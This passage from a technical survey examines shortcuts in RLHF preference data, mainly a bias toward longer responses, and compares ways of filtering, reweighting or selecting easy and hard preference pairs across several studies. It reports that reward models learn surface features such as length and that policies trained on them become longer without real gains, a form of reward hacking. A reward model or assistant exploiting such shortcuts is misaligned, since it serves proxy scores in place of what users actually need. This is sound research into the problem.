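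This result is harder to interpret than a high hypothesis-only score on SNLI. A hypothesis alone should not determine whether a premise entails it, but one response can be better than another regardless of the prompt, for example because the other contains a false claim or breaks off midway. The accuracy of a response-only model therefore reflects both shortcuts and real differences in quality. Such a model can also miss shortcuts that involve the prompt, such as a preference for responses that repeat the user's words.

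### Easy pairs matter mainly at the start

The weight of 1 − σ(reward gap) that a pair has in training comes from the slope of the loss. For a pair with reward gap g, the loss is −ln σ(g), and the slope of σ(g) is σ(g) × (1 − σ(g)), so the slope of the loss is:

−σ(g) × (1 − σ(g)) / σ(g) = −(1 − σ(g))

Each update therefore pushes the gap up with a weight of 0.02 when the gap is 4, 0.5 when it is 0 and 0.98 when it is −4. A pair that the model confidently gets wrong has about 55 times the weight of one it gets right with the same confidence.

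At the start of training, all gaps are close to zero and every pair has a weight of about 0.5, so the most common pattern has the most influence. Suppose that 1,000 pairs all have the same difference in length, and the longer response won in 600 of them. Those 600 pairs push the model towards longer responses with a total weight of 300, and the other 400 push back with 200. A model that can use only length learns to score the longer response 0.41 higher. The 600 easy pairs then have a weight of 0.4 each and the other 400 have 0.6, so both sides add up to 240 and learning stops, with the model still preferring longer responses.

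Removing easy pairs late in training does little, because the model has already learned from them and their weight is already low. To have much effect, a filter has to remove them before a new model starts training. Reward models often train for only one epoch, so the model sees each pair only once. An easy pair that comes up late in the random order may have little effect on the model even without a filter.

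### Where the length shortcut shows up

Data maps of real preference pairs support the idea that the easy pairs are the ones with the shortcut. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Origin of the preferences | Pairs in which the longer response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | Human judgments of long answers to questions | 55.7% |
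| Stack | 100,000 | Upvotes for answers on StackExchange, a technical forum | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 40,000 | A language model, instructed to write a good and a bad response | 63.1% |

They trained reward models based on Llama-7B for five epochs and recorded the reward gap of every training pair after each epoch except the first, which was noisy. Most pairs, like pair B, had an average gap near zero that changed little during training, so the models had learned no clear preference for them even after several passes through the data.

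Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by average gap and calculated how often the longer response had won in each group. The longer response had won more often in groups with a higher gap. It had usually won in the pairs that the model got right with confidence, but had lost in the overwhelming majority of those that the model got wrong with confidence. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT.

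Any model that gives length a little weight would show some of this, because length then raises some gaps and lowers others. The confident mistakes are better evidence, because the worst of them should have included both long and short responses if the model had based its strong preferences on quality. The results show that the model had learned little with confidence apart from a preference for longer answers. They don't show that length itself caused that preference, since longer answers may also contain more information.

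The shortcut also affected the assistants that Singhal and colleagues trained with these reward models using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

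They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scores a response by how close its length is to a target. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting assistant to the untrained one 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The learned rewards were hardly more useful than a formula that ignores the content, though the judges may also have a length bias.

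The direction of the shortcut depends on the data. A reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on preferences for harmless responses had a length correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safest answer. A filter designed to counter an unfair advantage for longer responses would make that dataset worse.

### What happened when half of the pairs were gone

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the training data. Length balancing deletes pairs until the longer response wins as often as the shorter one at every length difference. Confidence-based truncation (C-TR) selects about half of the pairs by their average reward gaps and trains a new reward model on them. Random pairing keeps every pair and adds new ones in which a response to the prompt beats a response to a different prompt.

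The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt:

| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | Stack accuracy | RLCD accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack correlation | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
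| C-TR | 58.8% | 59.5% | 77.2% | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Random pairing | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80.0% | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Singhal and colleagues do not make it fully clear which pairs C-TR dropped. They introduce it as a way to remove easy examples and describe the reported version as training on low-confidence examples, which suggests that they dropped the pairs with the highest gaps. But their selection rule requires a pair's average gap to be below θ₁ and above θ₂, with θ₁ smaller than θ₂, and no number meets both conditions. If "and" should be "or", C-TR kept the pairs at both ends and dropped those in the middle, which are neither easy nor confidently wrong. The appendix describes maps for both kinds of cut.

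The WebGPT results are more consistent with cutting out the middle than with dropping the half with the highest gaps. Dropping that half would have removed mostly pairs in which the longer response won, so the correlation with length should have fallen sharply, as it did with balancing, but it fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. Singhal and colleagues also found that cutting out the middle left the shape of the map unchanged, and they suggest that the remaining pairs still taught the model to prefer longer responses. When they removed the easy pairs from RLCD instead, the new model's gaps clustered more tightly around zero, which means it had become less certain in general, much as RoBERTa-large failed to learn from WinoGrande without easy examples.

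Whichever pairs it dropped, C-TR worked poorly. It lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by 10.5 points on Stack, and substantially reduced the correlation only on Stack. The loss of accuracy is hard to judge because the experiment had no random-subset control, so part of the loss may come from training on half as much data. The test pairs also share the length bias of the training pairs, so a model that stops using length loses the accuracy it gained from that bias.

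The assistants trained with these reward models show how misleading the second problem can be. On Stack, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy by 8.1 points, but the judges preferred the assistant trained with it to the standard one 57% of the time, and its responses averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. The assistant trained with C-TR won only 44% of its comparisons on both Stack and WebGPT, and 50% on RLCD.

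Balancing didn't work everywhere. On WebGPT, accuracy fell almost to chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length stayed at 0.62 even though length no longer predicted the label in the training data. Other features correlated with length may still have predicted the label, for example if the responses written to be bad were also less detailed.

### Removing pairs with very different lengths

A simpler filter uses only the lengths of the two responses, not the model. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Data Checklist* on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), whose preferences come from Reddit upvotes.

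They first measured the shortcut with V-information, the average of the pointwise scores over a dataset. A preference label contains at most one bit. T5-base, a small language model, got 0.117 bits from the full text of SHP pairs and 0.066 bits from the difference in length alone. Length provided 0.037 bits on pairs in which crowd workers had judged the helpfulness of an assistant's responses. When the researchers removed the length difference in SHP by repeating the shorter response until both were equally long, T5-base still got 0.031 bits, so it could use only a little information in the text besides length.

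Zhang and colleagues then dropped every pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. They trained Mistral-7B on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. Preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability, fell by only 0.11 points. The average response shrank from 108.8 to 56.6 words.

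The filter removes a pair whether the longer or the shorter response won, so it also deletes many counterexamples to the shortcut. It may work because a model learns about length most easily from pairs with large length differences. The experiment has no random-subset control, but a random subset would have kept the mix of lengths, and training on one seems unlikely to halve the length of the model's responses. A more serious gap is that preference accuracy measures how well the model ranks existing responses, not the quality of the shorter responses it writes. Some of the 89,000 deleted pairs must have contained a full explanation and an answer that was too brief.

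In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed unpredictable pairs instead of predictable ones. They scored each pair by pointwise V-information and dropped those with negative scores, where the text made the recorded preference look less likely. On pairs about harmlessness, this filter kept 35,000 of 43,000 pairs and raised preference accuracy from 60.4% to 64.6%, while a random 35,000 gave 60.7%. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the responses, dropping almost half of the pairs changed preference accuracy by only half a point. So for these datasets, pairs that contradict what a model has learned were more often harmful than useful as counterexamples. A filter that keeps only the pairs a model gets wrong would increase the proportion of such pairs.

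### Pairs that the model can rank without the prompt

Length is only one feature of a response. Mao and colleagues try to measure everything in a reward gap that doesn't depend on the prompt, without listing the features. They split the gap into two parts:

reward gap = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap

The prompt-free gap is the number d for which the average of σ(reward gap − d), taken over prompts that could have led to these two responses, is 0.5. Once d is subtracted, the model has no preference between the responses on average. If three equally likely prompts give gaps of 3, 2 and 1, then d is 2. For the prompt with a gap of 3, this leaves 1 as the part that depends on what the user asked. Raising d always lowers the average, so binary search can find the right value.

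During training, Mao and colleagues compute the prompt-free gap for every pair in a batch, update the reward model only on pairs with a small gap, and return the others to the training data for later. This discards no pair permanently, and the gap is always computed with the current model. They report that the resulting reward models generalise better and lead to better assistants than standard training.

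The weak point is the choice of which prompts to average over. A long, specific response is very unlikely to have come from any prompt but its own, so with exact weights the average would consist almost entirely of the original prompt, and nearly the whole gap would count as prompt-free. The result therefore depends on how the researchers approximate the weights.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added pairs using responses to other prompts, instead of postponing pairs. They started with 700,000 pairs and combined each prompt with its own two responses and four responses from two other prompts. A response to the prompt always beats a response to another prompt, which gives eight new pairs. Two responses to other prompts count as a tie, which gives six more. Every response wins some comparisons and loses others, so its length and formatting are less predictive of the label.

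Most of the 9.8 million new pairs are too easy, because an off-topic response is simple to recognise. To filter them, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original pairs, used it to score a random half of the new ones, and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. A pair with a clear winner stayed if the model gave that winner a probability of 0.8 or less, and a tie stayed if the model gave either response 0.7 or more. The original pairs and the kept pairs totalled 2.4 million, so about 35% of the new pairs that the model had scored passed the filter.

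This is a form of adversarial filtering, but it avoids two of the usual problems. All the original pairs stay in the dataset, so the model keeps its easy examples. The labels of the new pairs follow from how the researchers built them, so the pairs that the model gets wrong are seldom mislabelled, as they often might be in human preference data.

The new reward model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs, compared with 80.6% for the one trained on the original pairs. It gained 14.0 points on difficult chat questions and 5.4 on safety but lost 4.0 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to choose training pairs for an assistant. With the new model, the assistant's responses averaged 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, was 52.5% instead of 33.5%. Leaving out the ties made little difference. These comparisons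 don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the added pairs, and Liu and colleagues present the filter only as a way to reduce the amount of data.

They suggest that results on mathematics and code got worse because shortcuts matter less there. Another possible reason is that the method treats any signal that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact, even though a calculation error is often visible from the response alone.

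### Giving such pairs less weight

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps every pair but gives less weight to those that the current model seems to rank by a shortcut. Before training, it uses simple rules to create altered versions of each chosen response, for instance by removing bullet points, repeated sentences or confident phrases. The content should stay the same, so a reward model that judges content should score every version about the same.

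At each step, the method compares the reward gap of the original pair with the gaps of the altered ones. The sensitivity of a pair is the average size of the change, plus a penalty for each version that now loses to the rejected response. The weight of the pair is then:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Suppose a pair's original gap is 1.5, and it falls to 1.1 without the bullet points and to 0.9 without the repetitions. The average change is 0.5, so the pair gets half its normal weight. If the gaps had stayed between 1.4 and 1.6, the pair would have kept at least 0.9 of its normal weight. Length lowers a pair's weight only if the model depends on it.

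The researchers trained reward models based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for one epoch. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 74.2% for the larger one. Most of the gain came from the hard part of the test, where surface features are a poor guide to quality. Accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one, while accuracy on the easy part hardly changed. Training needed about 12% more computation.

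When the researchers computed the sensitivities only once, before training, overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, below that of standard training. Computing them once after the first 5% of training gave 67.7%, and most of the gain required frequent updates. This fits the advantage of repeated scoring in AFLite and Audit-Prune. But an untrained reward model has no shortcuts yet, so the comparison is weak evidence about filters that score examples with a fully trained model, as *RRM* and C-TR do.

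Varying the minimum weight is a more direct way to compare deleting pairs with keeping them at low weight. Accuracy on three benchmarks rose and then fell as the researchers raised the minimum, so keeping a little influence for the most sensitive pairs worked better than removing almost all of it. The differences are between single settings of one model, and no control gave lower weights to random pairs.

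The method also depends on the rules that alter the responses. For ordinary conversations, an altered response needs to share only 55% of its words with the original, so a rule that shortens the response could remove a caveat. A reward model that rightly scored the shortened response lower would then appear to rely on length.

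## Selecting preference pairs by difficulty

A reward gap can also measure difficulty. A pair is easy for a model if it scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, and hard if the two scores are close or in the wrong order. Researchers can rank pairs by gap and train on one end of the ranking without knowing which shortcuts the data contains, but they disagree about which end to keep.

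There are plausible arguments for and against favoring hard pairs. Hard pairs have more weight in training, and Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response had usually won in the easy ones. But if the gap between the two responses is small or negative, the label may be wrong.

### Results that favour easy pairs

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ranked pairs by difficulty using an oracle, a reward model whose scores they assumed to be correct. They trained reward models on the selected pairs, and also trained policies (the language models that write the responses) with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially with smaller base models. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training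 compute, and the advantage of easier pairs remained when the reward estimates were noisy.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. Using the Bradley-Terry model, they calculate how far the loss on a finite set of pairs is likely to be from its expected value. This error is smaller when the preference gaps are large and consistent. Filtering preference data by gap for three open models produced reward models with higher calibrated accuracy and better assistants. The result also held for DPO.

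The Bradley-Terry model also implies that labels are unreliable when the gap between two responses is small. If the true gap is g, an annotator prefers the worse response with probability σ(−g). This probability is 2% for a gap of 4 and 12% for a gap of 2, but 38% for a gap of 0.5. A label on a very close pair is not much better than a coin flip, even if the annotator is careful.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on UltraFeedback in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They measured difficulty by the difference between the dataset's ratings of the two responses, which was below one point for about half of the pairs. They split the dataset into three levels of difficulty, took 5,000 random pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B separately on each sample with DPO. They evaluated the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 questions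 with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Both the win rate and the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, fell as the training pairs got harder.

DPO itself may be part of the reason. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so training can lower the loss while making both responses less likely. Pang and colleagues cite several papers that found this problem, known as likelihood displacement, in pairs of similar responses.

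They also tested SelectiveDPO, a 2025 method by Gao and others, who warn about the risks of difficult examples. It measures difficulty by the DPO loss on validation data and discards the hardest pairs. On Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate was 30.4% with SelectiveDPO and 16.8% with ordinary DPO, but the length-controlled rates were 8.9% and 9.4%. This could be because SelectiveDPO's answers were longer, as one would expect if the easy pairs favour length. The comparison is loose because Pang and colleagues took the ordinary DPO model from another group's release. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, SelectiveDPO scored 1.1% against 20.3%, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of selection.

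### Results that favour hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They calculate the gap without a reward model. DPO changes how likely a language model is to write a given response, and this change can serve as a score, called the implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × ln(probability after DPO / probability before DPO)

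Here β is a constant. If β is 0.1, and DPO made the chosen response 20 times as likely and the rejected one 5 times as likely, the implicit rewards are 0.30 and 0.16, and the gap is 0.14.

Qi and colleagues computed the gaps with a Llama-3 model that had already gone through DPO, and used the selected pairs to train other models. One was a reward model based on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which they tested on RewardBench. Accuracies are in percent:

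| Dataset | Pairs | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The selected pairs had a higher total score than a random subset of the same size on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points. The full data, which was ten times larger, still did better on three of them. Results also varied widely by type of question. With Skywork, the selected pairs scored 77.9% on difficult chat questions, against 68.9% for the full data, but 61.4% on reasoning, against 83.5%. They did worse than the full data on reasoning for all four datasets.

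The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. Its length-controlled win rate was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher with the selected pairs than with a random 10%. At a win rate of 18% on 805 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so none of these gains is convincing alone, though all four are positive. On Skywork, training on the selected pairs raised the win rate by 2.4 points over training on the full data, but training on a random 10% also raised it by 1.5, so most of the gain came from using less data.

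Training on 10% of the pairs reduces the total time by less than 90%, because two models first have to process both responses of every pair to compute the gaps. On Skywork, scoring, selection and DPO training took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for DPO training on all pairs.

The argument for this selection has a problem. Qi and colleagues point out that, among pairs with a positive gap, those near zero have the largest weight in training and are the ones the model is most uncertain about. However, they rank pairs by the signed gap, not by its distance from zero. A pair with a gap of −3 comes before one with a gap of 0.1, although the scoring model confidently prefers the rejected response in the first pair.

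Such pairs are common. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. If the Llama-3 scores disagree with the labels about as often, the lowest 10% consists entirely of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher.

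Pang and colleagues also argue for keeping hard pairs, but not for training on them with DPO. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the easier pairs, from the largest rating difference to the smallest. It then uses the roughly 7,400 hardest pairs for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model only on the chosen responses. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, it scored 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%.

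Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the preferences in hard pairs, so this result is not evidence that those preferences are informative. If two responses are both good and have nearly equal ratings, either is a suitable example to imitate, whichever the annotator chose. The method also depends heavily on how many pairs count as hard. With about 18,700 hard pairs, the length-controlled win rate fell to 6.5%, and with about 30,700 it fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training.

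### Ten reward models and three kinds of pair

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked at the whole range of reward gaps. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless responses, each in a different random order. They computed the mean and standard deviation of each pair's ten reward gaps. For about a quarter of the pairs, the mean was below zero, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had all trained on the opposite label.

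This resembles a data map with ten models in place of several epochs, and the researchers also distinguish three kinds of pair. Incorrect pairs have a clearly negative mean gap, strong pairs have a large positive one, and ambiguous pairs have one near zero. In one ambiguous pair, a user asks for help with a running routine. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is a question about what kind of program the user is looking for. The mean gap for this pair was 0.003, and the standard deviation was only 0.22.

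"Ambiguous" therefore means something different here. On the maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues, ambiguous examples have high variability. In this dataset, the models disagreed least about the pairs in the middle and most about those at either end. An ambiguous pair here is like the invented pair B in the previous section, for which the model never comes to prefer either response.

To check whether the gaps reflect label quality, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest mean gap, 54.4% of pairs with a mean gap near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest.

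The researchers then divided the training data into ten equal groups by mean gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two groups with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on the validation set. The next two groups gave models with about 50% accuracy, and the other six gave good models, though the best one did not come from the group with the highest gaps.

When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the two lowest groups, these pairs also produced useful reward models, so deleting them would have wasted information. But GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 82 of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest gaps. If GPT-4's labels are correct, reversing all 500 would introduce about one error for every five it corrects.

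These errors may be systematic. If all ten models had learned to score longer responses higher, they would give a negative gap to some pairs in which the shorter response was better. Reversing those labels would turn counterexamples to the length shortcut into examples that support it. The validation set would probably not reveal this, because it comes from the same source and may have the same length bias. The GPT-4 labels are a better check, but GPT-4 may also favor longer responses.

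When the model was trained on the tenth of pairs with the highest gaps, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the model learning surface patterns. One of their examples, with a mean gap of 9.16, is a request for a singer's home address. The chosen response begins with "No" and refuses, and the rejected one begins with "Yes" and supplies an address. A model could rank this pair correctly by understanding privacy or by learning to prefer responses that begin with "No" over ones that begin with "Yes".

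Their remedy is label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. With p for the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, the loss is:

loss = −(1 − α) × ln(p) − α × ln(1 − p)

If α is 0.1, this loss is lowest when p is 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. Larger gaps increase the loss, so the model can't keep lowering it by becoming more confident. Smoothing improved accuracy on the strongest pairs and worked especially well with a second change that requires larger gaps for pairs where the ten models had large gaps.

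This is only indirect evidence of a shortcut. Validation loss also rises when a model becomes overconfident, even if it has learned the right features, because each mistake then adds more to the loss. Wang and colleagues infer from the loss curves that surface patterns exist, but they do not identify them.

### A map of responses instead of training dynamics

In *Dataset Cartography for Large Language Model Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose the Alignment Data Map, which needs neither preference labels nor a training run. For each prompt, they take responses from several language models and an answer from GPT-4o, then use an embedding model to measure how similar each response is to GPT-4o's answer. The vertical axis shows the average similarity, a proxy for response quality, and the horizontal axis shows how much the similarity varies between responses.

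Each point therefore represents a prompt with all its responses, rather than a single labelled example as on a map of training dynamics. Variability measures how much those responses differ, rather than how a model's predictions change, so it is fixed before any training. Prompts with high variability tend to produce easy pairs, because one response is clearly closer to GPT-4o's answer than another. The map contains no information about what a model learns or when, so it can't show that a model solves a pair by a shortcut.

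Lee and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three equal parts. The third with the highest variability formed one region, and they split the rest into a half with high and a half with low average similarity. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on each part, with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that does not compare the model with its earlier version. The table shows win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo in percent, averaged over two benchmarks:

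| Training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, SimPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High average | 48.5 | 36.3 | 45.2 | 49.4 |
| Low average | 47.8 | 17.9 | 42.2 | 31.7 |
| High variability | 36.2 | 19.9 | 39.4 | 28.1 |
| Random third | 46.3 | 19.0 | 45.0 | 31.7 |
| Full data | 49.6 | 31.1 | 47.8 | 46.1 |

The third of the data with the most variable responses did worst in three of the four columns, which supports choosing hard pairs over easy ones. But a small difference between responses helped only when both responses were good, since the low-average third did no better than a random third with SimPO. The advantage of the high-average third also came almost entirely from SimPO. With DPO, it was 2 points better than a random third on Mistral and about equal on Llama.

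GPT-4o was also the judge on both benchmarks. A model that trains on responses similar to GPT-4o's may learn to write like GPT-4o, and the judge may score that style higher. Lee and colleagues also note that the lengths of the two texts may affect the similarity scores. Their selection could therefore favour a shortcut that the benchmarks would count as an improvement.

They also use the map to find wrong labels, by comparing the UltraFeedback ratings with the similarity scores. One prompt asks for a short factual answer with no context. GPT-4o and another model both answered "LaVern Baker". That response was rated only 2.75 out of 5, while a response that named Cher and then added an unrelated question was rated 3.25.

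The statistic Lee and colleagues use can miss much larger disagreements. They treat the ratings and the similarity scores as two lists of numbers and compute the cosine similarity, which is high when the numbers in both lists have similar proportions. For example, four responses might have ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 and similarity scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.85. The two lists rank the responses in opposite order, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98. Lee and colleagues report very high values for over 87% of UltraFeedback, but we can infer little from this about how often the two rankings agree.

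### How many small-gap pairs to drop

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests how many preference pairs with a small gap between the two responses one can discard. The method turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?" A large language model, sometimes aided by a short program, scores two responses on every item, and the one with the higher weighted average becomes the chosen response. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is then trained on these pairs with DPO.

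The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one checklist item. They compared this filter with one that uses the difference in overall score. When they dropped the 20% or 40% of pairs with the smallest differences, the two filters gave nearly the same results on two tests of instruction following. When they dropped 90%, performance fell sharply with both.

They conclude that some of the harder pairs are worth keeping. But the experiment has no random-subset control, so the result may come from training on less data rather than from losing the harder pairs. The data came from 130,000 instructions, and the model trained for two epochs in batches of 1,024 pairs. If these settings stayed the same, a tenth of the data allowed only about 25 updates, perhaps too few for DPO to have much effect regardless of which pairs remained. Wibisono and colleagues often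 matched the results of training on the full data by using only the easiest 20%, so discarding most of the small-gap pairs is not always harmful.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in more than their conclusions:

| Study | Source of the gap | What the researchers trained | Pairs kept | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | Oracle reward model | Reward models, policies | Easiest 20% | Easy pairs |
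| Lin and colleagues | Reward difference | Reward models, policies | Large, consistent gaps | Easy pairs |
| Pang and colleagues | Ratings by a language model | Policies | 5,000 per difficulty level | Easy pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models | Reward models | Ten groups of 10% | Pairs with clear gaps, but not the clearest |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit reward | Reward models, policies | Hardest 10% | Hard pairs |
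| Lee and colleagues | Similarity to GPT-4o's answer | Policies | One third | Hard pairs with good responses |

Wrong labels explain part of the advantage of easy pairs. Like hard-to-learn examples, pairs with a small or negative gap can be mislabelled, disputed or just unusual. In HH-RLHF, labelling errors are so common in the groups with the lowest gaps that a model trained only on those groups learned the opposite of the intended preferences.

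Djuhera and colleagues found that removing such pairs can help, but not as the only filter. They combined five datasets and kept only pairs whose chosen response had the higher reward and whose prompt was well written. Training on the first version gave a slightly higher average score than training on TuluDPO, the best of the five, but lower scores on coding and instruction following. The filters had greatly reduced the share of information-seeking prompts. After they added back pairs for the weak areas, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.0% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0% when trained on TuluDPO, which had more pairs (the new dataset was 30% smaller). A filter based on reward gaps can therefore change which tasks a dataset covers, much as AFLite changes the balance of labels.

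But wrong labels may not be the whole explanation. Easy pairs still did better in the experiments by Wibisono and colleagues, where no pair has a wrong label if the oracle also decides which response counts as chosen.

The source of the gap probably matters more than any other difference. Qi and colleagues also applied their method to Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, apparently the same collection that Wang and colleagues used. A reward model trained on the 10% with the lowest implicit gaps scored 70.5% on RewardBench, against 68.0% for a random 10% and 71.1% for the full data. A model trained on the 10% with the lowest gaps under the ten reward models did worse than guessing. The two groups used different tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Either a low implicit gap is a much weaker sign of a wrong label than a low gap under the ten reward models,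 or the selection in practice differed from the signed ranking that the paper describes.

A pair can be easy under one scoring method and hard under another. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives an example in which the user asks for a sentence with the word "dense", and both responses are correct sentences about a forest. The checklist method scores them 97.3 and 96.6. A language model without a checklist scores both 100, which makes the pair as hard as possible. Skywork's reward model scores them 33.1 and 8.0, which would make the pair easy. If that gap comes from style, selecting easy pairs by this reward model's scores would favour pairs that teach its stylistic preferences.

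UltraFeedback shows the same problem on a larger scale. Three of the groups trained 7- or 8-billion-parameter policies on parts of it. Easy pairs did best when the gap between responses was measured by ratings, and hard pairs did better when it was measured by implicit rewards or similarity to GPT-4o's answer. Because the ratings also determined the labels, a small rating gap always means a near tie, whereas a small implicit reward gap can also mean that the scoring model gave the rejected response a much higher score.

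The findings do not vary consistently with model size. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs helped smaller models most, but Qi and colleagues found that hard pairs beat random ones for both a 2-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter policy. The amount of data might matter, since Sorscher and colleagues found that hard examples are more useful in large datasets. SHP is by far the largest of Qi and colleagues' four main datasets, and the only one on which the hardest 10% beat the full data in reward modelling. However, four datasets are too few to test this, especially since they also differ in many other ways.

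One experiment suggests that difficulty alone is a poor guide. Qi and colleagues also tested SDPO, which they describe as preferring pairs with large margins and low uncertainty. In reward modelling, it scored lower than their own selection but higher than a random 10% on all four datasets. Choosing clear pairs and choosing hard ones can therefore both do better than random selection, perhaps because each removes a different kind of unhelpful pair.

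### Which studies tested for shortcuts

If easy pairs contain shortcuts, a test with the same shortcuts will make them look better than they are. Wang and colleagues' validation set comes from the same source as their training data, and language models used as judges may prefer long answers, so some of the advantage of easy pairs could come from the tests. None of the main results in these studies comes from a test designed to make a known shortcut fail, as HANS does with word overlap.

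Qi and colleagues tested whether response length explains the gain from their selection. The pairs they selected from Skywork have responses about 7% longer than average, so they trained another reward model on the 10% of pairs with the longest responses. It scored 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 75.9% for their selection and 71.9% for a random 10%, so length doesn't explain most of the gain. The experiment doesn't measure whether the reward model trained on their selection prefers longer responses. Singhal and colleagues tested for that kind of preference directly by correlating length with reward.

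For policies, some evidence comes from length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which Qi and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both report. They reach opposite conclusions about hard pairs even after this correction, so the judge's preference for length can't be the main reason they disagree. But the correction covers only one shortcut, and it adjusts the score rather than the model. A policy that has learned to use confident phrases or bullet points can still win comparisons because of them.

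A more informative experiment would have people check the labels, then train reward models on easy, hard and random subsets of the same size and measure their accuracy on pairs in which the better response is shorter or more plainly written. If models trained on the easy pairs did well on ordinary test pairs but poorly on these, that would support the shortcut explanation. If they did well on both, there would be little reason to remove easy pairs.
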